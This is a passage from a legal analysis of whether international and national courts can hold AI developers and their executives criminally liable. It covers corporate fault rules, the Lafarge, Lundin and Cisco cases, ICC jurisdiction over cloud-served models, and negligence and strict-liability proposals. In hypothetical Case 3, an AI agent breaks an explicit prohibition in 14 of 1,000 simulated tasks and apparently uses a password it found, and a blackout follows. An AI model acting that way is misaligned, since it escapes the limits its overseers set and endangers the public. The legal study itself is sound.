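The working paper would have made no difference in Case 3. The blackout probably fits none of the core crimes, and even if it did, nobody at either company had the required state of mind. Because nobody could have been convicted, the Court could not have given judgment against either firm, even though the developer as a whole had test results and a written warning and put its release schedule first.

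The developer in Case 1 would have escaped liability for a similar reason, because the working paper offered no way to combine what its different engineers knew. Clapham describes the company under this text as a sort of accessory to the individual's crime. That design addresses the worry that executives might hide behind their companies, but not cases where a company does serious harm through many employees who are each a little at fault.

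### A developer controlled by a non-profit

Some AI developers do not clearly fit the working paper's definition. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit in 2015 and later moved its commercial work into a company that the non-profit controlled. Suppose the developer in Case 2 has this structure.

The commercial company would probably be covered. It is a separate legal person, and under the phrase "concrete, real or dominant objective" a court would have to consider a company's conduct as well as its founding documents. Its lawyers might argue that its dominant objective is a public mission, but the prosecutor could point to investors who expect a return and a contract the company renewed for the revenue. The defence would also be weak because the definition covers "benefit" as well as profit, and treats "concrete", "real" and "dominant" as alternatives.

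The non-profit parent would be outside the Court's reach as long as it was registered as a non-profit and acted like one, even if its directors had approved the contract. A prosecutor could still charge those directors as individuals, but convicting them would expose the commercial company only if they also held a position of control in it and the company had consented. Control would be fairly easy to show where the same people sit on both boards. Where the non-profit only appoints the company's directors and its own leaders then override them informally, it would depend on how the law of the state of registration defines control.

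A non-profit laboratory that built the system itself and gave it to the ministry for free would be exempt altogether, even if it knew exactly what the police were doing. So would one that published a model's weights for a persecuting government to download. Staff at either laboratory could still face charges as accomplices, but the Court could not fine the laboratory. A commercial developer that did the same thing for money could lose the proceeds.

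## Prosecuting companies in other courts

The ICC cannot try companies, but many national courts can, and a few international bodies could in principle. Not all of them limit a company's liability to crimes for which one of its leaders has been convicted, as the French proposal of 1998 would have done. A company has no mind, so every legal system that punishes companies needs a rule for deciding what a company intended or knew. Only some of these rules count knowledge that is spread among the staff.

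### Three ways to find fault in a company

Suppose that in Case 1 three of the developer's employees each know one fact. A test engineer knows that the targeting system has a 3% error rate on converted buildings. A mapping analyst knows that there are about 1,000 of these buildings where the air force will use it. The liaison engineer knows that officers will no longer approve each launch. Anyone with all three facts would expect the system to attack about 30 civilian buildings without anyone approving the launches. None of the three knows the other two facts, and the vice-president in charge of military sales has seen only a summary describing the system as accurate.

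To convict a company, courts in many countries look for a guilty person near the top of it. English judges traditionally accepted only the few people who made up its "directing mind and will". The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the request. Prosecutors charged the operator with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge ordered an acquittal because no single senior person had been careless enough to be guilty, and English law did not allow the jury to add several people's failings together.

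British law has since become much stricter on companies. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) traces the change from a special offence of corporate manslaughter, through offences of failing to prevent particular economic crimes, to section 250 of the 2026 Act. Under section 250, which came into force on 29 June, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their title. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company cannot use its compliance procedures as a defence. Prosecutors need not show that the organisation authorised the conduct or even knew of it, according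 to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq.

Section 250 covers all offences, so it should include genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, which Parliament wrote into English law in 2001. If an English court with jurisdiction convicted the chief executive in Case 2 of aiding the detentions, the developer would be guilty as well, since renewing contracts is part of a chief executive's job. Under the 1998 text, its lawyers could have argued that the company never consented. It is not yet clear how prosecutors will use the power. Pinsent Masons found that they had not charged any company under a 2023 law that applied the same rule to economic crimes.

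Section 250 would not help with the 1,000 converted buildings. The vice-president is probably a senior manager, but hasn't committed an offence. The new rule makes more people count as the company, but does not combine what they know.

American federal courts reach much further down the hierarchy, holding a company liable for a crime by any employee who was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. An engineer who knowingly helped the ministry in Case 2 could make the developer liable even if the chief executive had never heard of the list. But this rule also requires a guilty employee, so it would not reach the developer with the converted buildings, which has none.

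Some American judges have therefore pooled what employees know. The leading example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The appeal court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, because large companies divide up information. Jurors still had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully. In 2010 another federal appeal court, in a fraud case, doubted whether a company can have a guilty intent that none of its staff had. If a court pooled employees' knowledge in the targeting example, it would treat the developer as knowing that about 30 mistaken attacks were coming, but that would not show that the developer wanted them.

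Under Australia's federal criminal code, a court can find that a company intended an offence, knew of it or was reckless about it because its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence. The code covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Here a prosecutor would ask why test results never reached the liaison staff, who decided that the vice-president needed only a summary, and whether engineers who held up a sale lost their bonuses. The answers might show that the company preferred its managers not to know. But the prosecutor would need to prove something close to tolerance of attacks on civilians, and tolerance of careless testing falls short of that. The code also lets courts add together the conduct of several employees, but only to prove negligence, which is usually not enough for the core crimes.

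| Where the court looks for fault | What the prosecutor must show | The developer with 1,000 converted buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager (Britain, France) | A leader or representative committed the offence for the company or within their authority | Not guilty, since the vice-president knew too little |
| Any employee (US federal law) | An employee committed the offence at work, partly for the company's benefit | Not guilty, since no employee had the full picture |
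| Pooled knowledge (some US rulings) | Employees together held the relevant information | Knew of about 30 likely errors, but intent is still unproven |
| Organisation (Australia) | The company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence | Depends on whether it tolerated unlawful attacks or only poor testing |

### Treaties and tribunals that cover companies

The Malabo Protocol, which African Union leaders adopted in 2014, has the clearest international rule on knowledge scattered among a company's staff. It would give a new African court power to try 14 crimes, including the four core crimes, and Article 46C extends that power to legal persons other than states. A company can have knowledge "even though the relevant information is divided between corporate personnel", which describes the targeting example almost exactly. To prove intention, the prosecutor can show that the offence was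 the company's policy, and a court can attribute a policy to the company if it is "the most reasonable explanation" of what the company did.

The Protocol needs 15 ratifications to enter into force and has far fewer. African governments may be holding back partly because it also gives serving heads of state and senior officials immunity and would be expensive to run. The article on companies remains a model for other drafters, but nobody can bring a case under it.

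One international tribunal has convicted a company, but for contempt, a much less serious offence than the core crimes. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon was set up to try the people who killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005. It charged two Lebanese media companies with contempt after they published material about people they presented as its confidential witnesses. A judge ruled that he could try only human beings. An appeals panel disagreed in October 2014, interpreting "person" in the tribunal's rules to include companies. The tribunal later acquitted the broadcaster Al Jadeed, but in 2016 it convicted the newspaper publisher Akhbar Beirut and its editor-in-chief, and fined the company €6,000.

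This precedent gives prosecutors at the ICC little help. The Rome Statute specifies natural persons, but the text that the Lebanon tribunal was interpreting did not, and the panel was protecting the tribunal's own proceedings. The case does show that an international court can handle a corporate defendant. Companies can instruct lawyers, plead and pay fines, which answers some of the practical worries that delegates had when they negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998.

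The Ljubljana–The Hague Convention, which states adopted in May 2023 to help each other investigate genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, leaves the punishment of companies to national law. It requires its parties to make legal persons liable for those crimes, but a state whose law does not recognise corporate crime can comply with civil or administrative penalties. If the Rome delegates had accepted the same arrangement for national courts, they might have got round the problem that so many countries did not prosecute companies.

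The proposed treaty on crimes against humanity has a similar but weaker clause. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished the draft treaty in 2019. Under draft Article 6(8), states would establish the liability of legal persons "where appropriate" and subject to their national law, again with a choice of criminal, civil or administrative liability. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate the treaty. A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in 2027. Even if the clause survives the negotiations, a government could argue that corporate liability was not "appropriate" in its system and change nothing.

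### Lafarge in France

France has come closest to trying a company for complicity in a core crime. Article 121-2 of its penal code, a version of the senior-manager rule, makes a company liable for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. The defendant is the cement maker Lafarge, which owned 98.7% of a subsidiary that ran a plant at Jalabiya in north-eastern Syria.

Other French companies left Syria in July 2012. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept its plant running with Syrian employees. They told the court about snipers, checkpoints, kidnappings and threats of dismissal if they stayed at home. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) describes how the company used intermediaries to pay Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham so that trucks and workers could pass. The judges put the payments in 2013 and 2014 at nearly €5.6 million.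 The defence said the armed groups had extorted the money. The court replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant, and that it had gained from the arrangement, including by weakening its Turkish competitors.

On 13 April 2026 the Paris criminal court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaking international sanctions. It fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for the financing offence, and a further €4.57 million jointly with four former executives. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison, and Christian Herrault, a deputy, five. The company and all the other defendants appealed. Lafont and Herrault left prison on 26 May, according to IFHV, a research institute in Bochum.

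The case was well suited to the senior-manager rule because someone at the top of the company had the knowledge. According to the court's press release (Tribunal de Paris, 2026), Lafont authorised the plant to continue with precise knowledge that this meant funding terrorist groups. So the judges did not need to combine what a security manager in Syria knew with what an accountant in Paris knew.

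The offence also has an undemanding mental element. Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), by a law firm that thinks the judgment too harsh, explains that the court required only that the defendants paid money knowing it was going to terrorist organisations. They did not have to want an attack or share the groups' beliefs, and no attack had to follow. The judges relied on internal documents, press coverage of the atrocities and the company's efforts to disguise the payments. Gide also warns that the court took a broad view of when a parent company is liable for a subsidiary whose management it interferes in. That view could matter to an AI developer that sold to a ministry through a local subsidiary and directed the contract from its headquarters.

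However, financing terrorism is not a core crime. The charge of complicity in crimes against humanity comes from a separate investigation that began with a complaint in 2016. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, ruled that Lafarge could face the charge. It held that an accomplice need not belong to the criminal group or share its aims, and that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose can be enough, even if the motive is to keep a business open. A Paris appeal court then confirmed the charge, as Swissinfo reports in *Complicity in crimes against humanity*, and the Cour de cassation upheld it again in January 2024. No trial date has been set. ECCHR, one of the organisations behind the complaint, objects in *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* that the judicial inquiry has lasted almost eight years.

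The 2021 ruling would help a prosecutor in Case 2. The chief executive who renewed the contract wanted revenue, as Lafarge did, and knew of credible reports of detentions. But if the interior ministry also collects vehicle taxes and issues passports, it lacks the "purely criminal purpose" that made Lafarge's payments incriminating in themselves. The prosecutor would then need to show that the developer knew what this particular system was for.

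The fine was about a fifth of what Lafarge had paid the armed groups. French law caps a company's fine at five times the individual maximum, so judges could not have imposed a larger one for the financing offence. Lafarge agreed to pay far more, $778 million, for related conduct in the United States. It pleaded guilty there in 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations, according to Dawn's *French court jails cement firm’s ex-CEO over IS funding*. A French conviction for complicity in crimes against humanity could have heavier consequences, because judges may also confiscate a company's property or dissolve the company.

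### Lundin in Sweden

Swedish prosecutors charged two former leaders of the oil company once known as Lundin, Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, with complicity in grave war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. According to the indictment, the company wanted to explore for oil in an area that the Sudanese government did not fully control, and its leaders asked the government to make the army responsible for security there. The army and allied militias then bombed and burned villages to clear the way. Prosecutors say the two men understood that the troops would fight unlawfully or were at least indifferent to whether they did. Both deny the charges.

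Swedish law can treat indifference as a form of intent, close to dolus eventualis. Prosecutors at the ICC would need to prove more, which could help a supplier's defence. The case therefore tests whether a national court will convict executives who sought safe access to an oilfield, a lawful aim, but did not care how a government provided it.

The company, now called Orrön Energy, faces financial claims in the same trial. Swedish courts do not convict companies in the ordinary sense, but they can fine a company for a crime committed in the course of its business and confiscate the gains. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 3 million kronor. In August 2023 they raised their claim for the gains to about 2.38 billion kronor, nearly 800 times the proposed fine, according to Orrön Energy's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023). The company disputes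 both the claim and the method of calculating it.

The trial opened in September 2023 and took 243 days (Stenlund, *Advokater i Lundin-målet har fått miljoner*, 2026). The court planned to give judgment on 3 December 2026 but postponed it until 17 February 2027 because the judges need more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E Samuelson, a defence lawyer, told Johansson that anything but a complete acquittal was unthinkable (*Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

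Whatever the result, the slow pace of the case should worry anyone relying on such prosecutions to control AI companies. The alleged crimes ended in 2003, and the first judgment will come more than 23 years later. After a similar delay, an AI model sold today would be long obsolete, and many of the people who built it would have moved on.

### Cisco in the United States

Victims can sometimes sue a company when no prosecutor will charge it. Falun Gong members sued Cisco, but the case ended in June without a trial. They had some promising evidence. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) describes leaked documents from 2008 in which Cisco treated China's "Golden Shield" as a sales opportunity, and a presentation from the same year in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. The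 engineer's email in Case 2, which mentions a list of believers, is much vaguer.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) on the question of who may create new claims, not on this evidence. Writing for the majority, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the choice belongs to Congress, partly because such suits nearly always touch on foreign policy. Earlier decisions had suggested that a small class of new claims might be permissible, but the majority considered this class "a null set". Cisco had also asked the justices to decide whether a helper must act for the purpose of assisting the crime or only needs to know of it. The Court left that question out when it agreed in January to hear the case, so American law still has no final answer to the question that would matter most for Case 2.

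Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the Falun Gong members, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the court had cleared the way for American companies to help repressive governments. That is broadly right about civil suits under the Alien Tort Statute, though by Scheffer's figures only 52 of the 300 filed by 2022 had succeeded. The ruling's reasoning also applies to individuals, so it bars new claims against them too. It does not affect criminal law, so American prosecutors could still charge another company as they charged Lafarge.

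Other defendants began using the ruling within weeks. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, who had sued the military contractor CACI. The court had held the company liable for employees who allegedly conspired with soldiers to abuse detainees. In July, CACI (2026) sought dismissal of the case, arguing that under *Cisco* the court never had the power to hear it.

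### Whether charging companies closes the gap

Corporate liability is most useful when an international crime has clearly taken place and the staff who helped each knew only some of the facts. Case 2 would be an example if nobody wrote the June memo. One engineer knows that the model picks out members of a religious minority. An account manager knows that the police collect the results every morning. A press officer has read the testimony from former detainees but doesn't know that the ministry is still a customer. The chief executive renews the contract knowing none of this. Each of them could probably defend themselves against a charge of complicity, even though the company is helping to run a persecution and its staff together have all the evidence. Under Malabo's Article 46C, a court could find that the company knew, but under the British and French rules it probably could not.

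Pooling employees' knowledge may be unfair when it leads a court to find that a company knew something no person in it knew. Supporters of pooling can answer that the company chose how to divide the work, profits from the division and could have required people to report upwards. Without pooling, managers also have a reason to stop staff from sharing what they know, much as the commanders Kwik discusses have a reason not to order inquiries.

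The objection to pooling employees' knowledge is that a large company would then "know" almost everything, including things that are false. A frontier developer may employ thousands of people, some of whom think its next model is dangerous while others think it is harmless. If a prosecutor can pick out the three messages that turned out to be right, the company is judged in hindsight. A company that failed to connect three facts has been careless, so convicting it of *knowing* punishes negligence as if it were knowledge. This objection is strong when the facts were buried among thousands of others. It is weaker when somebody had the job of putting them together, or when managers had told staff not to write things down. It may also weaken as companies give AI assistants access to their internal documents. A developer whose assistant could have connected the three facts in a minute will find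 it harder to argue that the task was impossible, though that still only shows what the company could have known.

Even with pooling and the extra facts about the 1,000 converted buildings, the prosecution in Case 1 still fails. At best, pooling gives the company the same knowledge as a commander who knows how many errors to expect, and that probably isn't enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The company also didn't launch the attack, and it can't be an accomplice if the commander committed no crime.

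Some rules on corporate fault appear to do better because they implicitly lower the standard. Article 46C accepts "actual or constructive knowledge", which includes things that a company should have known. A court could use this to convict the developer in the altered Case 2 even if no employee had read the testimony, provided a competent company would have. But this rule reaches further because it accepts negligence as a form of knowledge, and lawmakers could do the same for individuals. If negligence is too little for an international crime when the defendant is a general, accepting it when the defendant is a company needs a justification. A possible one is that companies do not go to prison, so a wrong conviction does less harm, though it still harms employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

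Pooling the staff's knowledge would add little in Case 3, because the chief executive had read the safety team's warning. Even with everything the staff knew, an accident was possible rather than nearly certain. A policy-based test would not help either, because the most reasonable explanation for the release is that the company wanted to keep to its schedule. A prosecutor could argue that the decision was gross carelessness by the organisation, and that might well succeed in a country with an offence like corporate manslaughter. It would fail at an international court, because the blackout probably fits none of the core crimes, whoever the defendant is.

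## Which courts have jurisdiction over the people who run AI companies

The ICC's jurisdiction over an AI executive depends mainly on where the crime happened and on the executive's nationality. National courts can sometimes have wider jurisdiction.

### Territory and nationality

Under Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute, the ICC has jurisdiction if the conduct occurred on a member state's territory, or on a ship or aircraft registered there, or if the accused is a member state's national. A non-member can also accept the Court's jurisdiction by a declaration, as Ukraine did in 2014 and 2015, about a decade before it joined. Otherwise the Court has jurisdiction only if the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, as the Council did for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a referral, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed one for Syria. Without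 a referral, the Court cannot try a non-member's nationals for aggression, even if they attacked a member.

In Case 1 the school is in a member state, so the Court has jurisdiction over the air commander and the liaison engineer although their own country never joined. In Case 3 the blackout killed people in two member states, so the Court could act on the basis of location, but the prosecutor cannot proceed because there is no crime to charge. In Case 2 the detentions took place in a non-member state, so the Court normally could not try the interior minister. Oddly, it could try the developer's chief executive, who is a national of a member state. The Statute does not require the main culprit to be tried before an accomplice.

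Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither country is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States signed the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, in 2000 but told the UN in 2002 that it would not ratify it. China voted against the treaty in Rome. France, where Mistral is based, is a member, and so is the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. But the ICC tries people, so a company's location matters less than its managers' citizenship. Because Canada is a member, the court has jurisdiction over a Canadian who runs a product team in San Francisco for a core crime committed anywhere in the world.

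The American government says that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no authority to try Americans without American consent. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), by the law professor Marc Weller, traces this objection to the principle, still in force, that international courts can decide disputes between states only if those states agree. The usual reply is that France can try an American who commits murder in Paris, and may ask an international court to hold the trial instead. Weller adds that any state may try foreigners for atrocities, so states should be able to pool this power. ICC judges have gone further, claiming by analogy with the UN that the Court has an "objective" legal personality that binds even non-members. Weller calls this "somewhat daring", and the Court does not need it when the crime took place in a member state.

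### Crimes that cross a border

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), but Myanmar is not. The soldiers acted entirely on Myanmar's side of the border. However, deportation, unlike other forced displacement, requires that the victims end up in another country. In September 2018 ICC judges ruled that the Court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of it, takes place in a member state, so the victims' crossing into Bangladesh was enough.

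In November 2019, another panel authorised a full investigation and read "conduct" in Article 12 in a factual sense that can include an act's results. In the judges' example, a killing consists of both the act and the death, so Wilmshurst and colleagues conclude that the Court has jurisdiction even if only the death occurs in a member state.

This territorial jurisdiction does not cover crimes against the Rohingya committed entirely in Myanmar. If soldiers shot a family dead in their village, no part of those murders happened in Bangladesh. Prosecutors can use the shootings as evidence of how the army forced people out, but cannot charge them as separate murders. Likewise, if an AI developer's staff knowingly supplied the system that chose which villages to burn, the Court's territorial jurisdiction over them would cover only the crimes that crossed the border.

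### Computers, clouds and helpers abroad

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor applied these rulings to crimes committed with computers in its March 2025 draft policy. In its main example, a person in one state launches a cyber operation that kills hospital patients in another. The prosecutors think the war crime happens in both states, just as it would if the person had fired a missile, so the Court has jurisdiction if either state is a member. The Court would also have jurisdiction if the operation crashed an airliner registered in a member state. The draft also cites a 2024 ruling in which the English Court of Appeal held that someone who manipulates a computer in Britain from abroad commits an act in Britain.

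Some crimes, such as attacks on civilians, are legally complete even if no harm results. For these, the prosecutors were more tentative about basing jurisdiction on where harm occurred, and said they would consider how serious the harm was and how directly the conduct caused it. Some states claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad merely because it has effects at home, mostly in competition law. The prosecutors took no position on this "effects doctrine" because they thought the Court's existing approach covered nearly all the cases they were likely to see.

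The prosecutors' draft treats a cloud computing operation spread over several countries as conduct that may happen in all of them at once. Under the draft, malicious software crossing a member state's cables on its way elsewhere would not be enough for jurisdiction, and Wilmshurst and colleagues confirm that the final policy keeps this limit. In CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, the law professor Joanna Kulesza reads the final text as still allowing jurisdiction over widely distributed systems if the computer activity is an integral part of the crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues advise the Court to be conservative, since member states negotiated its powers carefully and may resent a broad reading.

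For AI developers, the most important passage in the draft concerns accomplices. The prosecutors noted that the Court had not yet ruled on how Article 12 applies to accomplices. Their minimum position is that the Court can try someone who helps with a crime committed in a member state, wherever that person was at the time.

### A model trained in California

Suppose a developer trains a model in California and serves it to customers from data centres in Virginia and in two ICC member states, Ireland and Japan. A militia uses the model to identify villagers who support its rivals, then kills them. Two of the developer's managers, an American and a Canadian, learn of the killings from a credible report but keep the militia's account open because it pays well, and the killings continue. Whether the ICC has jurisdiction over the managers depends on the details.

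| Where the killings and the computing happen | American manager | Canadian manager |
|---|---|---|
| Killings in a member state | Yes, on the prosecutors' minimum position | Yes |
| Killings in a non-member state, with answers computed in Ireland | Unsettled | Yes, by nationality |
| Killings in a non-member state, with answers only passing through Irish cables | No | Yes, by nationality |
| Villagers driven from a non-member state into a member state | Yes, for the deportation | Yes |

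The company trained the model in California, but this matters little for jurisdiction because nobody there was helping the militia at the time. The importance of the servers in Ireland is less clear. A prosecutor could argue that the managers helped by supplying answers, that the company's machines produced those answers in Ireland, and that conduct in the cloud occurs wherever the computers are. The defence would reply that the crime is murder and no part of any murder took place in Ireland.

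The defence has the better argument if the company's software sends each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity, because jurisdiction over the American would then depend on how busy the Virginia servers were that afternoon. The prosecutor would have a much stronger argument if the company had set up dedicated servers in Ireland for this customer, or if the managers had approved the renewal from the Dublin office.

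### Gravity and the priority of national courts

ICC judges decide whether a case is grave enough to hear by looking at the scale, nature, manner and impact of the crimes. In 2014 the Court's prosecutor declined to investigate Israel's 2010 raid on the *Mavi Marmara*, an aid ship bound for Gaza. The Court had jurisdiction because the ship was registered in the Comoros, a member state, but the prosecutor thought ten deaths and the surrounding events were not grave enough. All three cases in this report involve far more victims.

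Prosecutors can also be more selective about cases than the Statute requires. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the prosecutors' final policy is to prosecute only "those most responsible", who are not always the highest-ranking people. In the medium term, the prosecutors expect to investigate conduct in cyberspace mainly when it accompanies or facilitates physical crimes. Case 2 fits that description because the software helped police arrest people. The chief executive is less responsible than the interior minister, but would be one of the most responsible people the Court could try.

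Under complementarity, the ICC could not pursue the chief executive in Case 2 if the developer's home state genuinely investigated him or her, even if the investigation ended without charges. In 2020 the Court's prosecutor closed an examination of abuse of Iraqi detainees by British forces because she could not conclude that the British authorities were unwilling to investigate genuinely. The rule also covers investigations by states that are not ICC members, so American authorities could prevent the ICC from trying a Californian executive by investigating in good faith. If no state with jurisdiction investigates, complementarity does not stop the ICC from proceeding.

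### Universal jurisdiction

Under universal jurisdiction, some national courts can try a foreigner for crimes committed against foreigners abroad. Wilmshurst and colleagues count about 106 states that allow some form of it for at least one international crime. Argentina's courts have received a complaint accusing Myanmar's leaders of genocide against the Rohingya. That complaint can cover the killings in Myanmar that the ICC cannot charge separately.

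Many countries attach conditions to prosecuting international crimes committed abroad. British courts can generally try foreigners for such crimes only if they live in Britain or serve with its forces, although anyone can face trial there for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. An American executive who knowingly supplied the police in Case 2 and later moved to London would therefore face some risk of prosecution. Swedish prosecutors need government approval before they charge someone with an international crime committed abroad. Argentina recently told its prosecutors to look for some link to the country, such as a victim who lives there.

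A company's chief executive normally has no immunity from foreign courts. International law gives immunity to serving heads of state and some ministers, and lawyers disagree about whether lower officials can claim immunity for international crimes. In Case 2, a national court might therefore be able to try the supplier but not the head of the government that bought the software.

A court still has to take custody of the defendant. Executives who stay in the United States or China have little to fear from foreign arrest warrants unless their own government decides to surrender them. American executives could also travel fairly freely to many ICC member countries, because in the 2000s the United States persuaded about 100 countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the Court. Those promises concern the ICC and would not necessarily prevent a trial in a national court.

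### The Court's capacity in late 2026

The ICC is in a poor position to take on American technology companies. The US Treasury sanctioned the Court itself on 9 October 2026, after sanctioning more than a dozen people, including the Court's president, Tomoko Akane. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the stated reason was the Court's jurisdiction over crimes by Americans abroad. The United States also objects to the 2024 arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Like the United States, Israel is not a member of the Court, but the judges found jurisdiction because the alleged crimes took place in Gaza, which they treat as the territory of a member, Palestine.

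The sanctions freeze the Court's assets under American control and restrict its dealings with Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury also issued four licences that soften the effect. One allows the activities needed to keep the Court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department presented this as time for member states to address American concerns. In December, member states approved terms for diplomatic contacts intended to soften or delay the sanctions (van den Berg, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026).

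Another licence covers information technology services, which shows how much the Court depends on American suppliers. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe a cloud-based evidence store and a review platform with generative AI tools, and the prosecutors launched their work on cyber-enabled crimes at a 2024 conference held with Microsoft. A supplier may also be involved in the events under investigation. For example, prosecutors might be investigating a company that provides AI to an army while storing their evidence on that company's servers.

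allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) records that Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, three of the seven states now leaving the Court, gave notice in June. Hungary cancelled its withdrawal four days before it was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026). The Court can still investigate crimes committed while a departed state was a member, as judges allowed for Burundi in 2017. But crimes committed in a state after its withdrawal takes effect fall outside the Court's territorial jurisdiction, so a developer that sells to the army of a departing state becomes harder to reach over time.

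The prosecutor's priorities may also change. Member states plan to elect the next prosecutor in December 2027, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*. The policy on cyber-enabled crimes creates no legal rights, so the new prosecutor could revise it.

Getting access to a company's records may be the greatest difficulty. ICC prosecutors cannot issue subpoenas or search warrants and must ask states to do so. Member states have to help, which according to CircleID includes compelling companies to hand over evidence. Prosecutors also lack much of the expertise needed to analyse complex systems and expect to rely on borrowed staff and outside laboratories. Experts would probably have to explain why a model recommended a particular village, and some of them may work for its developer or a competitor.

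Records in the United States are much harder to get. American law limits when technology companies can give foreign governments the contents of customers' messages, though the United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that ease this. Prosecutors elsewhere sometimes go through American companies' Irish subsidiaries, which Irish courts can order to produce data. That could help them get a militia's chat logs, but an internal safety memo may exist only at the company's headquarters. A 2002 American law generally forbids American courts to cooperate with the ICC.

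In Case 2, the head of policy's memo is in a member state, so that state's police could seize it. In Case 3, if the developer's home state were the United States, the prosecutor might never see the safety team's memo unless an employee handed it over, and the employee would first have to ask a lawyer whether that would breach the sanctions.

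## Lower fault standards, new crimes or other branches of law

Even with every document from the developer's headquarters, a prosecutor in Case 3 could prove only that the chief executive knew of a risk, which is not enough under Article 30. States could lower the standard of fault or create a new crime covering dangerous AI. They could also leave the core crimes unchanged and rely on laws that do not require a guilty mind.

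### Punishing carelessness

Coco, drawing on earlier work with Talita Dias, suggests that international criminal law could extend to negligence, so that courts could convict people who take too little care in designing or deploying AI. This would also remove the incentive to stay ignorant that Kwik describes, because a commander who refused to order an inquiry could be convicted for failing to learn what it would have found.

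In Case 1 the commander dropped the approval step after two errors, the liaison engineer vouched for an update without seeing a relevant test, and the procurement official filed away a warning that the commander needed. A court might find all three negligent, but the overloaded operator probably did what a reasonable operator would have done. Coco notes that manufacturers of autonomous weapons do not usually owe a duty of care to the people who use the weapons or may be hit by them. Lawmakers would probably have to create such a duty before a developer's carelessness could count as negligence.

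They would also have to define how much care a reasonable developer takes. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* lists the lack of clear standards of care among the main obstacles to convicting anyone for negligence, along with the difficulty of predicting what AI systems will do and of tracing the causes when they fail. Surgeons and airline pilots have detailed procedures that a court can check their conduct against. Such procedures are harder to establish for frontier developers, who do something new every few months. If judges decide what would have been reasonable after 6,000 people have died, a two-month delay will always look like a small sacrifice.

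That objection is weak against the liaison engineer, since nobody needs an industry standard to see that vouching for an untested update is wrong. Lawmakers could also protect developers from being judged in hindsight. A Council of Europe discussion paper proposes acquitting people when the risk was unknown or totally unforeseeable under the state of the art. It also proposes tolerating some errors, such as a useful chatbot giving false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. The agent in Case 3 broke an explicit prohibition in 14 of 1,000 simulated tasks, 140 times that rate, and the developer had measured this before the release.

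### Strict liability for "ultrahazardous" attacks

Christine Carpenter, whose 2025 article Coco summarises, thinks strict liability could apply to AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous". Courts would consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can eliminate it, and how uncommon the activity is. A prosecutor would not have to explain what happened inside an opaque system or what anyone expected it to do.

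The test for ultrahazardous activity comes from American civil law. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of dynamite blasting, which can send debris somewhere unexpected even if everyone takes care, so the blaster is liable without proof of negligence. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the idea to AI because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

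An AI cyber weapon that spreads by itself would probably meet Carpenter's test, because the risk is enormous, care cannot contain it, and very few people release such weapons. It is less clear whether the agent in Case 3 would. Ordinary care, such as not leaving a password where the agent could find it, might have prevented the blackout, and AI agents are becoming more common every month. In any case, Carpenter's proposal is about attacks, and nobody attacked the grid.

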